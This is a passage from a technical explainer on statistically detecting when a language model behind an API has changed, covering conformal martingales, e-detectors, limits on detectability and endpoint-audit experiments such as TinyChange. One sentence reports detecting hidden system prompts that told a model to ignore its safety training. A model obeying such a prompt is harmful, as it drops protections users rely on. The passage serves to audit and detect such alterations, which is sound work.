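Vovk and colleagues call the gambler's money a conformal test martingale. Since the monitor doesn't know whether the rate will rise or fall, they use a strategy called the Simple Jumper. It divides the money equally among ε = 1, ε = −1 and no bet, and before each bet it redistributes 1 percent of the total equally among the three. On the four answers above, it would end with 1.04.

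After a long period in which 30 percent of answers are "yes", the p-values of "no" answers lie between 0 and 0.7 and those of "yes" answers between 0.7 and 1. If the rate of "yes" answers then rises to 0.5, half of the p-values lie above 0.7, up from 30 percent. The bet with ε = 1 initially gains about 0.053 nats per answer, compared with 0.0872 for a gambler who knows P and Q. The gain shrinks as the new answers join the ranking and the p-values move back toward a uniform distribution.

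### Why the gambler must not see the answers

The p-values have the same uniform distribution whatever P is, so one bet can be fair for every P to a gambler who sees only the p-values. The same bet may not be fair to someone who also sees the answers. Suppose a model with a true "yes" rate of 0.3 has just given two "no" answers. The next p-value will lie between 0.67 and 1 if the answer is "yes" and anywhere between 0 and 1 if it is "no", so its average is 0.6 and a bet on high p-values is favourable. The bet is unfavourable after other pairs of answers. The average p-value over all pairs is exactly 0.5, so the bet is fair only to someone who cannot tell which pair came up.

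This limits how the monitor may choose when to stop. Choe and Ramdas (2026), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, simulated an unchanging stream with a rate of 0.3 and stopped each run at the first five "no" answers in a row. Over 10,000 runs, the conformal score averaged 1.39 when stopped, although a valid e-process can average at most 1. The universal-inference score averaged 0.25.

Reading the raw answers does not change the conformal score's path, so the bound on false alarms still holds. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the score ever reaches 100 on an unchanged stream is at most 1 percent. A monitor who raises an alarm only at a fixed threshold can therefore look at anything. Problems arise if the monitor stops because of something in the raw answers and then presents the current score as evidence, or averages it with an e-process.

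Choe and Ramdas show how to correct the score for those uses. The monitor replaces the score with (M − 1 − ln M)/(ln M)², where M is the highest value the score has reached so far. The result is valid at any stopping time, but it is much lower than M at ordinary thresholds. A peak of 100 is reduced to 4.5, and the score has to reach about 8,100 before the adjusted value reaches 100.

### How much depends on the score and the bet

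To test their method, Vovk and colleagues trained algorithms to predict quality ratings from chemical measurements of 1,000 white wines, ran the detector on another 1,000 white wines, and then switched to red. With an alarm threshold of 100, the median delay was 55 red wines when the score was a neural network's prediction error, and 29 when it was the distance to the most similar wine in the training set. When the score was another algorithm's absolute error, the median delay was 720, and in at least a quarter of the runs the detector raised no alarm during the 1,000 red wines. The false-alarm guarantee was the same for all three scores.

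Like the one-sided Wald test, a conformal score falls while nothing changes, which delays detection of a later change, so Vovk and colleagues also built a conformal version of CUSUM. With a threshold of 10,000, it guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 observations. On the wine data, it detected the change about as quickly as the plain conformal test with a threshold of 100.

The Simple Jumper detects changes only in the average p-value. If a model's answers became more variable in length while their typical length stayed the same, p-values would pile up near 0 and 1 and their average would stay near one half. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) extends the method with Legendre polynomials. The second polynomial, 6p² − 6p + 1, is positive near 0 and 1 and negative in the middle, so a bet on it gains when p-values are more spread out. Higher-degree polynomials respond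 to more complicated shapes in the p-value distribution.

Combining the polynomials produced far more evidence on the wine data, but most of it came long after any reasonable alarm. With the wines in their original order, the final score was about 10^56 for the Simple Jumper and 10^89 for a combination of three polynomials. In a separate trial with a threshold of 100, a combination of two polynomials reduced the median delay only from 86 wines to 83. With a threshold of one million, the median delay fell from 165 wines to 141.

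The combined bets also lost more when nothing changed. On the shuffled wine data, the three-polynomial score fell to about 10^−18, compared with 10^−8 for the Simple Jumper. Hallberg Szabadváry addresses this by averaging versions that move money between bets at different speeds. One of these versions never gains or loses, which keeps the averaged score above one fifth. The comparison covers only one dataset, and there is no theory yet of how fast these scores grow.

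### Betting on the order of two answers

*Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (Saha and Ramdas, 2023) hides much less from the gambler, who first sees each pair of answers without their order. If a pair contains one "yes" and one "no", the gambler bets on which came first. In an exchangeable stream the two orders are equally likely, so the bet is fair for every P. The gambler sees all the earlier answers, and the only restriction is that the monitor cannot stop partway through a pair. The method works for any type of answer.

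Betting on the order of the two answers in each pair is a poor way to detect an abrupt change between two sets of independent answers. Both orders are equally likely when the two answers come from the same side of the change, so only a pair that straddles it can provide evidence, and one pair can at most double the gambler's money. The two-stream bet in the previous section avoids this problem because it pairs each new answer with one from a reference source.

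Pairwise betting is useful when each answer depends on the one before. A router that sends runs of consecutive requests to the same machine could plausibly cause this. Saha and Ramdas simulated four streams with this kind of dependence. Their pairwise betting test gathered more evidence than the conformal test in three of them, but universal inference did better than pairwise betting.

The ranking is different for abrupt changes. Choe and Ramdas simulated a rate that dropped from 0.5 to 0.2 after 500 answers and returned to 0.5 after another 100. The conformal score rose to about 10,000, while the universal-inference score with the dependence-seeking predictor barely changed. When each answer depended on the previous one, universal inference detected the dependence and the conformal test did not. An average of the universal-inference score and the adjusted conformal score detected both the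 temporary drop and the dependence, reaching about 100 for the drop.

The same pattern appeared when Choe and Ramdas tested whether days with large price movements in the S&P 500 share index came in random order between 2019 and 2023. Universal inference responded sooner to the cluster of such days in March 2020, and the conformal test responded in 2022. Someone who doesn't know what kind of irregularity to expect should probably combine the two. Someone monitoring mainly for abrupt model changes should start with a conformal test, or with a universal-inference predictor that restarts. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) also builds on conformal martingales, because some other tests of exchangeability target different kinds of departure.

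### What "distribution-free" promises

Statisticians call these tests distribution-free because their false-alarm bounds hold for every distribution P. Someone monitoring a closed model with no baseline and no knowledge of the model can set a threshold of 100 and have at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm on an exchangeable stream.

The scores must be exchangeable too. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines what happens to this assumption when the system under test keeps learning and also produces the scores. If a monitor scores answers with a machine-learning model and updates that model after answer 500, the scores before and after may differ even though the endpoint has not changed. Keeping the scoring model fixed throughout the test avoids this.

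The guarantee also doesn't cover estimating when the change happened, which people monitoring a model will usually want to know after an alarm. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* notes that standard distribution-free methods for locating the change are invalid here. They assume a fixed number of observations, but the number used in sequential detection depends on the data.

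Distribution-free detectors can be slow to detect a change. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) gives examples in which existing conformal detectors take a long time to react, whether they are set to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm or to achieve a given average run length before a false alarm.

A conformal test can miss some changes completely. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that the p-values can stay uniform after a drastic change, even if the monitor knows the old distribution fully and designs the best possible predictive score. A score that looks sensible can also hide a change, just as merging "no" with "unsure" did earlier. If the monitor scores each answer by how common it used to be, two answers that were equally common get the same score, so the gambler cannot win money from a shift between them.

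## How fast a change can be detected without a reference, and when it cannot

The tests of exchangeability keep their false-alarm bound whatever P is, but there is little theory of how quickly they detect a change. Saha and Ramdas provide such a theory for a monitor who knows only that P and Q belong to some broad class, such as every possible rate of "yes". The monitor can detect a change almost as quickly as someone who knew both distributions, provided the model first runs unchanged for long enough. No method can reliably detect a change that comes too early, even with unlimited later answers.

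### Earlier detectors for an unknown reference

Lorden's construction starts a new one-sided test at every answer. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) instead starts a new e-process at every answer and adds up the scores. The total is an e-detector, a nonnegative running score whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of answers collected by then. An alarm threshold of A guarantees an average run length of at least A, even if P could be any member of a large class.

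Shin and colleagues tried this on the scoring margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed no particular distribution, only that no margin exceeded 80 points, and set the average run length to at least 1,000 games. The detector flagged the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned. But the researchers had to specify in advance that the average margin was −1 or less before the change and above 1 after it. Someone who doesn't know how often a model outputs "yes" has no basis for choosing such thresholds.

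*Sequential Change Detection through Empirical Distribution and Universal Codes* (Malik and Bansal, 2021) uses a baseline sample instead. Its version of CUSUM estimates P from the baseline and replaces the unknown Q with a universal code, which compresses data from any source in a class almost as much as a method designed for that source. A run of answers that compresses well but is improbable under the estimated P counts as evidence of a change. The test deducts a fixed amount per answer so that errors in the estimate don't build up into a false alarm, but this also hides small changes. The chance that the baseline is misleading still limits the guaranteed average run length. If that chance is 1 percent, the guarantee stays below 100 answers, however high the monitor sets the threshold.

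Two more methods need neither a dividing line nor a baseline. Both use confidence sequences, which, like Lindon and Malek's method, give at each moment the set of rates that the data have not yet ruled out. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) compares a set built forwards in time with sets built backwards from the newest answer, and reports a change when they have no rate in common. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) starts a new forward set at every answer and raises an alarm when no rate is in all of them. The second method doubles the guaranteed average run length to 1/α and, unlike the first, does not require independent answers.

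Their bound on the delay is fairly loose. For a change from 0.3 to 0.5, it divides by 0.0204 nats, the divergence of 0.5 from the midpoint 0.4, instead of 0.0872 nats, the divergence of 0.5 from 0.3. With a target run length of 100,000, the proof also requires about 30,000 answers before the change.

### Betting against every constant rate

Saha and Ramdas combine the e-detector with the idea of a separate gambler for every rate. For each candidate distribution R and each starting time s, they take an e-process M(R, s, t), which is the money at time t of a gambler who joins with one unit just before answer s and bets against R. For a yes-or-no probe this can be the mixture test for a known reference, with R in place of P. The detector is

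D_t = min over R of [ M(R, 1, t) + M(R, 2, t) + … + M(R, t, t) ]

and it raises an alarm when D_t reaches A. All the gamblers who bet against the same rate pool their money, and one new gambler joins each pool with every answer. The alarm requires even the poorest pool to hold A units.

False alarms are rare. Suppose the rate stays at 0.3 forever, and consider the pool that bets against 0.3. Its bets are fair at best, so its expected money at any stopping time is at most the expected amount that gamblers have paid in. An alarm requires even the poorest pool to hold at least A units, so this pool must hold at least that much. Gamblers pay in one unit per answer, so an alarm takes at least A answers on average. The same holds for any other constant rate.

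Stopping the same argument after m answers gives a second bound:

P( false alarm within the first m answers ) ≤ m/A

With hourly probes and A = 100,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first year is at most 8.8 percent. An average run length above A would not guarantee this by itself. For example, a detector could toss a coin and raise an alarm at the first answer on heads or after 2A answers on tails. Its average run length would exceed A, but it would have a 50 percent chance of a false alarm at the first answer.

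Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, constructs a case in which no fair bet grows at a steady rate after the change. Yet a detector can still have an average run length within two answers of its target and a worst-case delay of at most two answers. Limits on how fast a detector can be therefore require the m/A bound, or something like it, which is stronger than a target average run length.

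With each new answer, the exact detector updates a score for every starting time, so the total work grows with the square of the number of answers. After a year of hourly probes, it updates 8,760 scores per candidate rate at each step, which a modern computer can do easily. A monitor with more data can drop some starting times. This lowers the pools and may delay an alarm, but both false-alarm bounds still hold.

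### The price of a lifetime guarantee

To limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, Saha and Ramdas give the gambler who joins at answer s a smaller stake π_s, with all the stakes in a pool adding up to at most one unit. The expected money in the pool that bets against the true rate then never exceeds 1, and an alarm threshold of 1/α limits the lifetime probability of a false alarm to α.

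The gambler who joins just after the change now starts with very little. Saha and Ramdas suggest giving the gambler who joins at answer s a stake proportional to 1/(s × (1 + ln s)²). If the change comes after 1,000 answers, the next gambler gets about one hundred-thousandth of a unit and needs 11.6 nats of evidence to break even. In general, a change after T answers takes about log T more nats to detect, plus a term that grows even more slowly. With α = 1 percent, the leading terms give a delay of about 186 answers for a change after 1,000 answers and 249 for one after 100,000. A test that started exactly at the change would need about 53.

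Any detector with a lifetime guarantee needs more answers to catch a change that could come at any time than one that could come only at a known time. Divide a year of hourly probes into separate windows of d answers, and suppose that if a change comes at the start of any window, the detector has a 90 percent chance of catching it before that window ends. The change can multiply the probability of an event within the window by at most about exp(0.0872d). On an unchanged stream, the detector must therefore raise an alarm in each window with a probability of at least about 0.9 × exp(−0.0872d). The windows don't overlap, so these probabilities add up, and their sum cannot exceed α. For α = 1 percent, d must be at least about 100, almost twice the 53 answers needed when the change can come at only one known time.

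A monitor who needs a guarantee for only one year can avoid some of this delay. Setting A to 876,000 in the run-length detector limits the chance of a false alarm in the first 8,760 answers to 1 percent and gives a leading-order delay of 157 answers. The lifetime detector would take about 216 answers to detect a change near the end of that year.

A lifetime guarantee also makes the average delay infinite. If the rate had been 0.5 from the start, the detector would have at least a 99 percent chance of never raising an alarm. If the rate instead changes to 0.5 after T answers, only those first T answers come from a different rate, and by chance they could look as if they also came from 0.5. There is therefore always some chance that the detector never detects the change, so Saha and Ramdas state the delay as a number of answers within which detection is very likely.

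### Ruling out that it was Q all along

For the run-length detector, Saha and Ramdas prove that the delay after a late change is, to leading order,

ln A / D(Q||P)

This is Lorden's formula for a monitor who knows both distributions. The theorem applies when T is much larger than ln A. As A grows, the probability of detecting the change within slightly more than this delay approaches 1. The theorem also requires a technical condition, which holds for any probe with finitely many possible answers if Q gives no probability to answers that were impossible before the change. If ln T is small compared with ln A, no detector that satisfies the m/A bound can be faster to leading order.

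T must be large because of the candidate R = Q. Suppose a model gives "yes" at a rate of 0.3 over 3,500 answers and 0.5 over the next 245. With A = 100,000, every pool needs 11.5 nats of evidence. The table shows how much evidence two of the gamblers typically have against different constant rates, ignoring their losses while learning.

| Constant rate | Gambler who joined at the change | Gambler who joined at the start |
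|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 21.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.35 | 11.6 | 11.4 |
| 0.40 | 5.0 | 61 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 268 |

The gambler who joined at the change has seen only answers produced at a rate of 0.5, so they cannot expect to make money by betting against that rate. Ruling out a constant rate of 0.5 requires answers from before the change.

The hardest explanation to rule out is a constant rate of about 0.35, which is not far from the overall share of "yes" and makes the recent answers less surprising than 0.3 does. Each new answer supplies 0.047 nats of evidence against this rate, about half of D(Q||P), so the pools need 245 answers to reach the threshold instead of the 132 in Lorden's formula. With a longer history, the early gambler can rule out rates closer to 0.3, so the hardest rate moves towards 0.3 and the delay towards 132.

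A short history causes another problem, because the early gambler's evidence shrinks as new answers pull the overall rate towards 0.5. With 1,000 earlier answers, these two gamblers' evidence against the hardest rate would peak at about 7.4 nats, some 600 answers after the change, and then decline. Saha and Ramdas prevent this in their general theorem by letting each gambler keep a reduced version of their highest score so far, using a correction like Choe and Ramdas's. The correction lowers a score of 82 nats, roughly what 1,000 earlier answers provide against a rate of 0.5, by about 8 nats.

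Answers from after the change are not enough by themselves to detect it, which also follows from a result by Ram and Ramdas (2026) in *Power-one sequential tests for P against P^c*. Let Q be the distribution of those answers. They show that if the null hypothesis contains distributions arbitrarily close to Q, no test with false-alarm level α can reject it under Q with probability above α. This is because, for any number of answers n, some distribution in the null hypothesis is so close to Q that n answers give almost no evidence against that distribution. The result applies to a monitor without a reference because its null hypothesis includes Q itself as a possible no-change distribution.

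Without a reference, a monitor who can still separate acceptable distributions from unacceptable ones can sometimes use a power-one test between the two classes. Ramdas gives the exact condition for such a test to exist. There must be a countable list of events, each depending on finitely many answers, such that every unacceptable distribution makes at least one of them more probable than any acceptable distribution does. When the possible answers can be listed, as with text, and a power-one test exists, events that depend on two answers are sufficient. The same condition determines whether a detector that satisfies the m/A bound can keep its delay, for each unacceptable distribution, within some multiple of ln A.

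### Changes that come too early

Saha and Ramdas show that the number of answers before a change limits how well any detector with a lifetime false-alarm bound can detect it. They compare a stream that changes from P to Q after T answers with one that comes from Q throughout. The two streams have the same distribution after the first T answers, so the divergence between them is only T × D(P||Q), however long they run.

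Whether a detector ever raises an alarm is a yes-or-no fact about the stream. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between the probabilities of an alarm in the two streams cannot exceed the divergence between the streams themselves. If p is the probability of an alarm on the stream that changes and q is the probability on the stream that doesn't, then

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ T × D(P||Q)

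The false-alarm bound requires q to be at most α. The left-hand side is then at least p ln(1/α) − ln 2, and rearranging gives

p ≤ ( T × D(P||Q) + ln 2 ) / ln(1/α)

For a change from 0.3 to 0.5 with α = 0.001, a monitor who collected 20 answers before the change has at most a 34 percent chance of ever detecting it. A 90 percent chance requires at least 68 earlier answers, or 72 by the exact inequality. A monitor who started after the change has at most a 0.1 percent chance, the same as the risk of a false alarm. Someone who sets up a detector because users have begun to complain may have started too late in this way.

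The table gives the minimum number of earlier answers needed for a 90 percent chance of detection at α = 0.001, calculated with the simpler formula. A real detector may need more.

| Change in the rate of "yes" | D(P\|\|Q), in nats | Earlier answers needed | At one probe an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.1 | 0.1537 | 36 | 1.5 days |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.0823 | 68 | 3 days |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.0216 | 256 | 11 days |
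| 0.3 to 0.31 | 0.00024 | 23,500 | 2.7 years |

The earlier answers serve as a baseline sample, and the limit resembles the one for a stored baseline. But a monitor who stores a baseline has to know that the model didn't change while collecting it, and this detector doesn't require knowing where the old answers end.

A detector with a finite average run length faces a similar limit if it satisfies the m/A bound, but the limit loosens with time because the detector eventually raises an alarm even if nothing changes. With A = 100,000 and 20 answers before the change, the chance of an alarm is at most 34 percent within 80 answers after the change and at most 51 percent within 980. These figures include some alarms that would have occurred without the change.

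A long history doesn't help if the monitor reduces the answers to a summary that the change doesn't affect, as in the earlier example that merged "no" with "unsure". A monitor can guard against this by trying several summaries, but *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) points out that the false-alarm calculation must then account for the search over both summaries and possible change times.

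### Simulated delays

Saha and Ramdas simulated the move from 0.3 to 0.5 after about 3,500 answers, with A = 100,000. The median delay was 314 answers, compared with 132 from the leading-order formula. With hourly probes, those delays are 13 days and five and a half days. The balance between the two gamblers gives a prediction of 245 answers, and Saha and Ramdas attribute the rest of the delay mainly to having to learn the rates. The ratio of the simulated delay to this prediction fell towards one at higher thresholds, where the history before the change was also longer. Their simulation used only two starting times, so the full detector would have raised the alarm at least as early.

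A test against a known rate of 0.3, started at the change, had a median delay of 153 answers. Not knowing the reference therefore roughly doubled the delay, even after 3,500 earlier answers. The leading-order formula predicts the delay poorly at thresholds that a monitor would use in practice.

A less variable measurement made much more difference. In the same experiment with a known mean of 0.3, replacing the yes-or-no answers with numbers between 0 and 1 that clustered around 0.5 raised the evidence per observation from 0.087 to 0.485 nats and cut the median delay to 28, although the mean moved by the same amount. A monitor who can use logprobs to get a probability from each reply might see this kind of gain.

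Saha and Ramdas compared their detector with repeated confidence sequences on normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1. The mean shifted after 500 observations, and A was 1,000. The table shows average delays over 4,000 runs, excluding those with an alarm before the change.

| Shift in the mean | ln A / D(Q\|\|P) | Saha and Ramdas | Repeated confidence sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
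| 1.00 | 13.8 | 17.3 | 28.5 |
| 1.25 | 8.8 | 11.3 | 16.3 |
| 1.50 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 10.9 |
| 2.00 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 6.3 |

The new detector was faster at every shift, and its advantage was largest at the smallest shift, where the older method took 65 percent longer. All of these shifts are large, though. The move from 0.3 to 0.5 is only 0.44 standard deviations, so the table is little help in judging subtle changes. Both detectors also assumed a known limit on the variability of the data.

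Saha and Ramdas drop that assumption with two detectors. The first looks for a change in the mean of normal data and allows any variance. After a shift of one standard deviation, it gains 0.347 nats per observation instead of 0.5, so its leading-order delay is 44 percent longer. The second, which tests for a change in either the mean or the variance, estimates the old variance from the data before the change and gains the full 0.5 nats. This one seems the better choice for monitoring, say, answer length, if there is a long enough history before the change.

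### When each answer depends on the one before

A live service's answers may not be independent. The proof of the false-alarm bounds still applies, because it requires only that each gambler's bets are fair given the answers so far. Saha and Ramdas use this to build a detector for a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of a "yes" depends on whether the previous answer was "yes" or "no". Each candidate is now a pair of probabilities, one for each possible previous answer, instead of a single rate, and the detector tests for a change in either probability.

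Such a detector can find changes that do not alter the overall rate. Suppose a model's answers are at first independent, and each is "yes" with probability 0.3. After an update, the chance of a "yes" is 0.65 following a "yes" and 0.15 following a "no". The overall rate is still 0.3, but the "yes" answers now come in clusters. Each answer provides 0.121 nats of evidence on average, more than when the rate changes from 0.3 to 0.5, and with A = 100,000 the leading-order delay is 95 answers. If the answers had been clustered like this from the start, the detector would treat the clustering as normal, whereas a detector that assumes independence could raise false alarms more often than its bound allows.

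*Sequential Change Detection under Markov Setup with Unknown Pre-change and Post-change Distributions* (Gulaguli, Singh and Bansal, 2025) extends Malik and Bansal's method to Markov chains. The test still depends on a baseline, which must now contain every pair of successive answers the unchanged model can produce. With 20 possible answers, there can be 400 such pairs.

The Markov detector's false-alarm bound applies only when each answer depends on the previous answer alone. If a router sends long runs of requests first to one machine and then to another with a slightly different rate, each answer also depends on earlier ones. The detector could then raise a false alarm when the router switches machines, even though the model has not changed.

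## Laboratory trials of fixed-size tests on altered models

The theory so far assumed a probe with only a few possible answers. Researchers who build tests for real models must first choose what to measure in an answer. They then check that choice by altering a model, such as by quantizing it, and counting how often the test detects the change.

All six methods described here follow the same basic procedure. The tester collects two samples of answers, computes a number that grows with the difference between them, and reports a change if that number is larger than an unchanged model would usually produce. The methods differ in the signal they use and in how the tester sets the threshold for reporting a change, which statisticians call calibration.

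### Three ways to compare text

Gao and colleagues compare whole completions. Their prompts were 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. Since completions of that length almost never repeat, their test uses a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two completions of the same prompt have the same token. The statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

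MMD = (average similarity of two old answers) + (average similarity of two new answers) − 2 × (average similarity of an old and a new answer)

In the running example, two old answers agree with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. Two new answers agree with probability 0.5, as do an old and a new answer. The MMD is therefore 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08, and it would be zero without a change. The kernel compares one position at a time, so it misses changes that affect only which words occur together. If a model that answered "red cat" or "blue dog" equally often switched to "red dog" and "blue cat" equally often, the MMD would still be zero.

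To calibrate the test, a tester who holds the weights draws both samples from the original model many times and records the MMD each time. Someone with only two fixed samples can shuffle the answers between them instead, though this may reduce power. Gao and colleagues applied three kinds of reduced precision and a watermark to five Llama and Mistral models. With ten completions per prompt, or 250 in all, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent at the 5 percent false-alarm level.

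The test was much weaker against the mildest alteration, 16-bit weights. Many endpoints return text instead of tokens, and changes were harder to detect by comparing characters. With character comparison, the test's power for Llama 3.1 8B was 100 percent against a 4-bit copy, 32 percent against a watermark and 7 percent against an 8-bit copy, the last barely above the false-alarm rate. Fine-tuning was easier to detect. After a single pass through about 1,000 programming examples, the token-based test detected the change more than half the time, although its prompts were unrelated to programming.

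Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, reduce each text to a few numbers, such as its word count, its sentiment, the variety of its vocabulary, or how predictable it is under an older model, GPT-2. Their statistic is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the two samples' cumulative curves for one such number. The distribution of this distance on unchanged data is known, so the test can be calibrated without simulation. To test several features together, they either divide the 5 percent significance level among them or combine the p-values with Fisher's method. Fisher's method assumes the features are independent, but they call their three features only "arguably independent".

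One study collected 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets from each of five OpenAI models, most of them since retired. As a control, it split each model's texts into halves, and the test correctly found no difference for any of the five. The test easily told the different models apart. The study then mixed the outputs of two models and compared mixtures with slightly different proportions. The test missed a difference of one percentage point but detected a difference of four points.

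That limit arises because the gap shrinks in proportion to the share of texts replaced. Replacing one model entirely with the other gave a gap of 0.365, so replacing 1 percent of the texts should give a gap of about 0.0037. With 22,000 texts in each sample, the gap has to exceed about 0.013 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Detecting the 1 percent replacement would take roughly 280,000 texts per sample, whereas detecting a complete replacement should take well under a hundred.

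A monitor can avoid the problem of long text by asking questions with few possible answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to relays, which are resold endpoints that pass requests on to other providers and could substitute a cheaper model. In five probes, two in Chinese and three in English, the model must pick from a set of options such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have strong preferences in such choices, and these preferences differ between models. Replies that break the required format form an extra category.

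For each probe, the test compares 50 new answers with 1,000 stored ones using Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over all categories in both samples. The expected counts come from the pooled samples, as in Gutman's test. In the running example, 300 "yes" answers out of 1,000 stored answers and 25 out of 50 new ones would give a p-value of 0.0028.

The test then has to combine five p-values. It uses the Cauchy combination:

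T = average of tan(π × (1/2 − p)) over the probes

combined p-value = 1/2 − arctan(T)/π

A very small p-value becomes a very large positive number, which dominates the average. If one probe gave 0.0028 and the other four gave 0.5, the combined p-value would be 0.014, whereas the average of the p-values themselves would be 0.40. The method is approximately valid for small p-values even if the probes are dependent.

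Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and ran 1,000 audits of 250 requests for each substitution. The mean combined p-value was between 0.001 and 0.0001 for most pairs and about 0.005 for the hardest pair. When the endpoint served the right model, the mean was between about 0.5 and 0.6, as one would hope. For four models they also report the share of correct decisions, which exceeded 99.5 percent. Because that share averages 15 substitutes with one unchanged model, it is compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 8 percent.

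The next trials used the right model and changed only its settings or system prompt. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69 percent of audits after minor changes, but DeepSeek Flash failed 99 to 100 percent of them when instructions about the style or format of answers were added. These failures are false alarms if the test is meant to check the model's identity, but most are correct detections if it is meant to detect changes.

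### Ranking answers against a local copy

Someone with the weights can learn more from each answer, because a local copy of the model gives the probability of every token. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 ordinary-looking prompts to the endpoint once and to the local copy 100 times. They score every answer by its average log-rank, the mean of the logarithms of its tokens' ranks. A token has rank 1 if the local copy gave it the highest probability at that point, rank 2 if the second highest, and so on.

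The test then finds where the endpoint's score falls among the copy's 100 scores, breaking ties at random. If 62 local scores are lower and three are equal, the result is a random number between 0.62 and 0.65. This is nearly the same calculation as the conformal p-value, but with the copy's answers in place of the stream's earlier ones. If the two models are identical, the 100 results are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and a Cramér-von Mises test measures how far they depart from an even spread. It adds up squared differences along the whole cumulative curve, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses only the largest difference.

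Zhu and colleagues consider a provider that sends only some requests to the altered model. They plot the test's power against the share of requests sent there, from 0 to 1, and report the area under the curve. A test that raised an alarm at random 5 percent of the time would score 0.05. A score of 0.89 could come from a test that always detected the altered model when its share was above 11 percent and never when it was lower. The table compares their rank test with MMD, using 100 requests to the endpoint for each.

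| Model | 4-bit copy, rank test | 4-bit copy, MMD | 8-bit copy, rank test | 8-bit copy, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.049 | 0.090 |

Neither test detected 8-bit copies well, and the rank test did no better than chance on two of the three models. Hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety training were much easier to detect, and the rank test scored between 0.858 and 0.895 on them. It also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass.

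As a control, Zhu and colleagues ran the same weights on a different graphics processor. The rank test detected a difference in 6 to 9 percent of trials and MMD in 8 to 14 percent, although both had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Even a local copy with identical weights is therefore a slightly imperfect reference.

### Log probabilities and the TinyChange benchmark

Sampling noise is the main obstacle for every method that reads text. A monitor who gets logprobs avoids most of it. In their logprob paper, Chauvin and colleagues send a one-letter prompt, "x", and ask for a single token of output together with the logprobs of the likeliest candidates. The values fluctuate slightly between identical requests, partly because a server processes requests in batches and the other requests in the batch affect the rounding. The method therefore averages each token's logprob over several requests.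 Its statistic is

S = average over tokens of | mean logprob in the old sample − mean logprob in the new sample |

If a token is missing from a reply because it did not make the list, the method substitutes the lowest logprob in that reply.

Calibration uses a permutation test. With ten old and ten new replies, there are 184,756 ways to split the 20 into two groups of ten. If nothing has changed and the replies are exchangeable, every split is equally likely. The tester computes S for many random splits, and the p-value is the share with an S at least as large as the real one. The false-alarm bound is exact only if the tester counts the real split among them. The paper's formula leaves it out, which makes little difference with thousands of splits.

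To compare methods on small changes, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model, with the size of the alteration going up in powers of two:

- full fine-tuning, on between 1 and 512 conversations, one per step;
- fine-tuning by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, for the same numbers of steps;
- pruning of between about 0.1 percent and all of the weights;
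- random noise added to every weight.

The experiment used 290 variants of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuning data were real conversations with GPT-4, chosen because they resemble what the models already produce and so change the models only subtly. Chauvin and colleagues mixed the logprob probes with random other requests to reproduce the fluctuations of a busy server. They compared each original model with itself 1,000 times and each variant with its original 1,000 times, always using ten answers per prompt from each side.

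The trials compared logprob tracking with Gao and colleagues' Model Equality Testing and with a simple benchmark, which compares the share of correct answers on 100 multiple-choice questions in abstract algebra. They measured detection accuracy by AUC, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

| Method | AUC | 95 percent interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
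| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

Logprob tracking clearly beat Model Equality Testing on these small changes, at about a thousandth of the cost. It also beat the algebra questions, with an even larger difference in price, but this lead is less certain because the intervals overlap and the experiment covered only five models.

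The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and, judging by the token counts, one request per prompt per hour. At that rate, which costs $0.14 a year, a monitor needs ten hours to collect ten new replies. Collecting all ten every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

The three methods differed most clearly in sensitivity on pruned models. To reach an AUC of 0.9, logprob tracking needed only a thousandth of the weights to be removed, the algebra questions a sixteenth, and Model Equality Testing half. LoRA fine-tuning was hard for all three methods to detect, apparently because it changes the weights so little. In the smallest model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as one step of full fine-tuning, and 256 steps of LoRA moved them about as far as a single full step.

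The choice of prompt hardly mattered. Among 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens, the longest improved the AUC by only about one percentage point over the shortest. This method could miss a change that doesn't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes answers shorter.

### What an AUC leaves out

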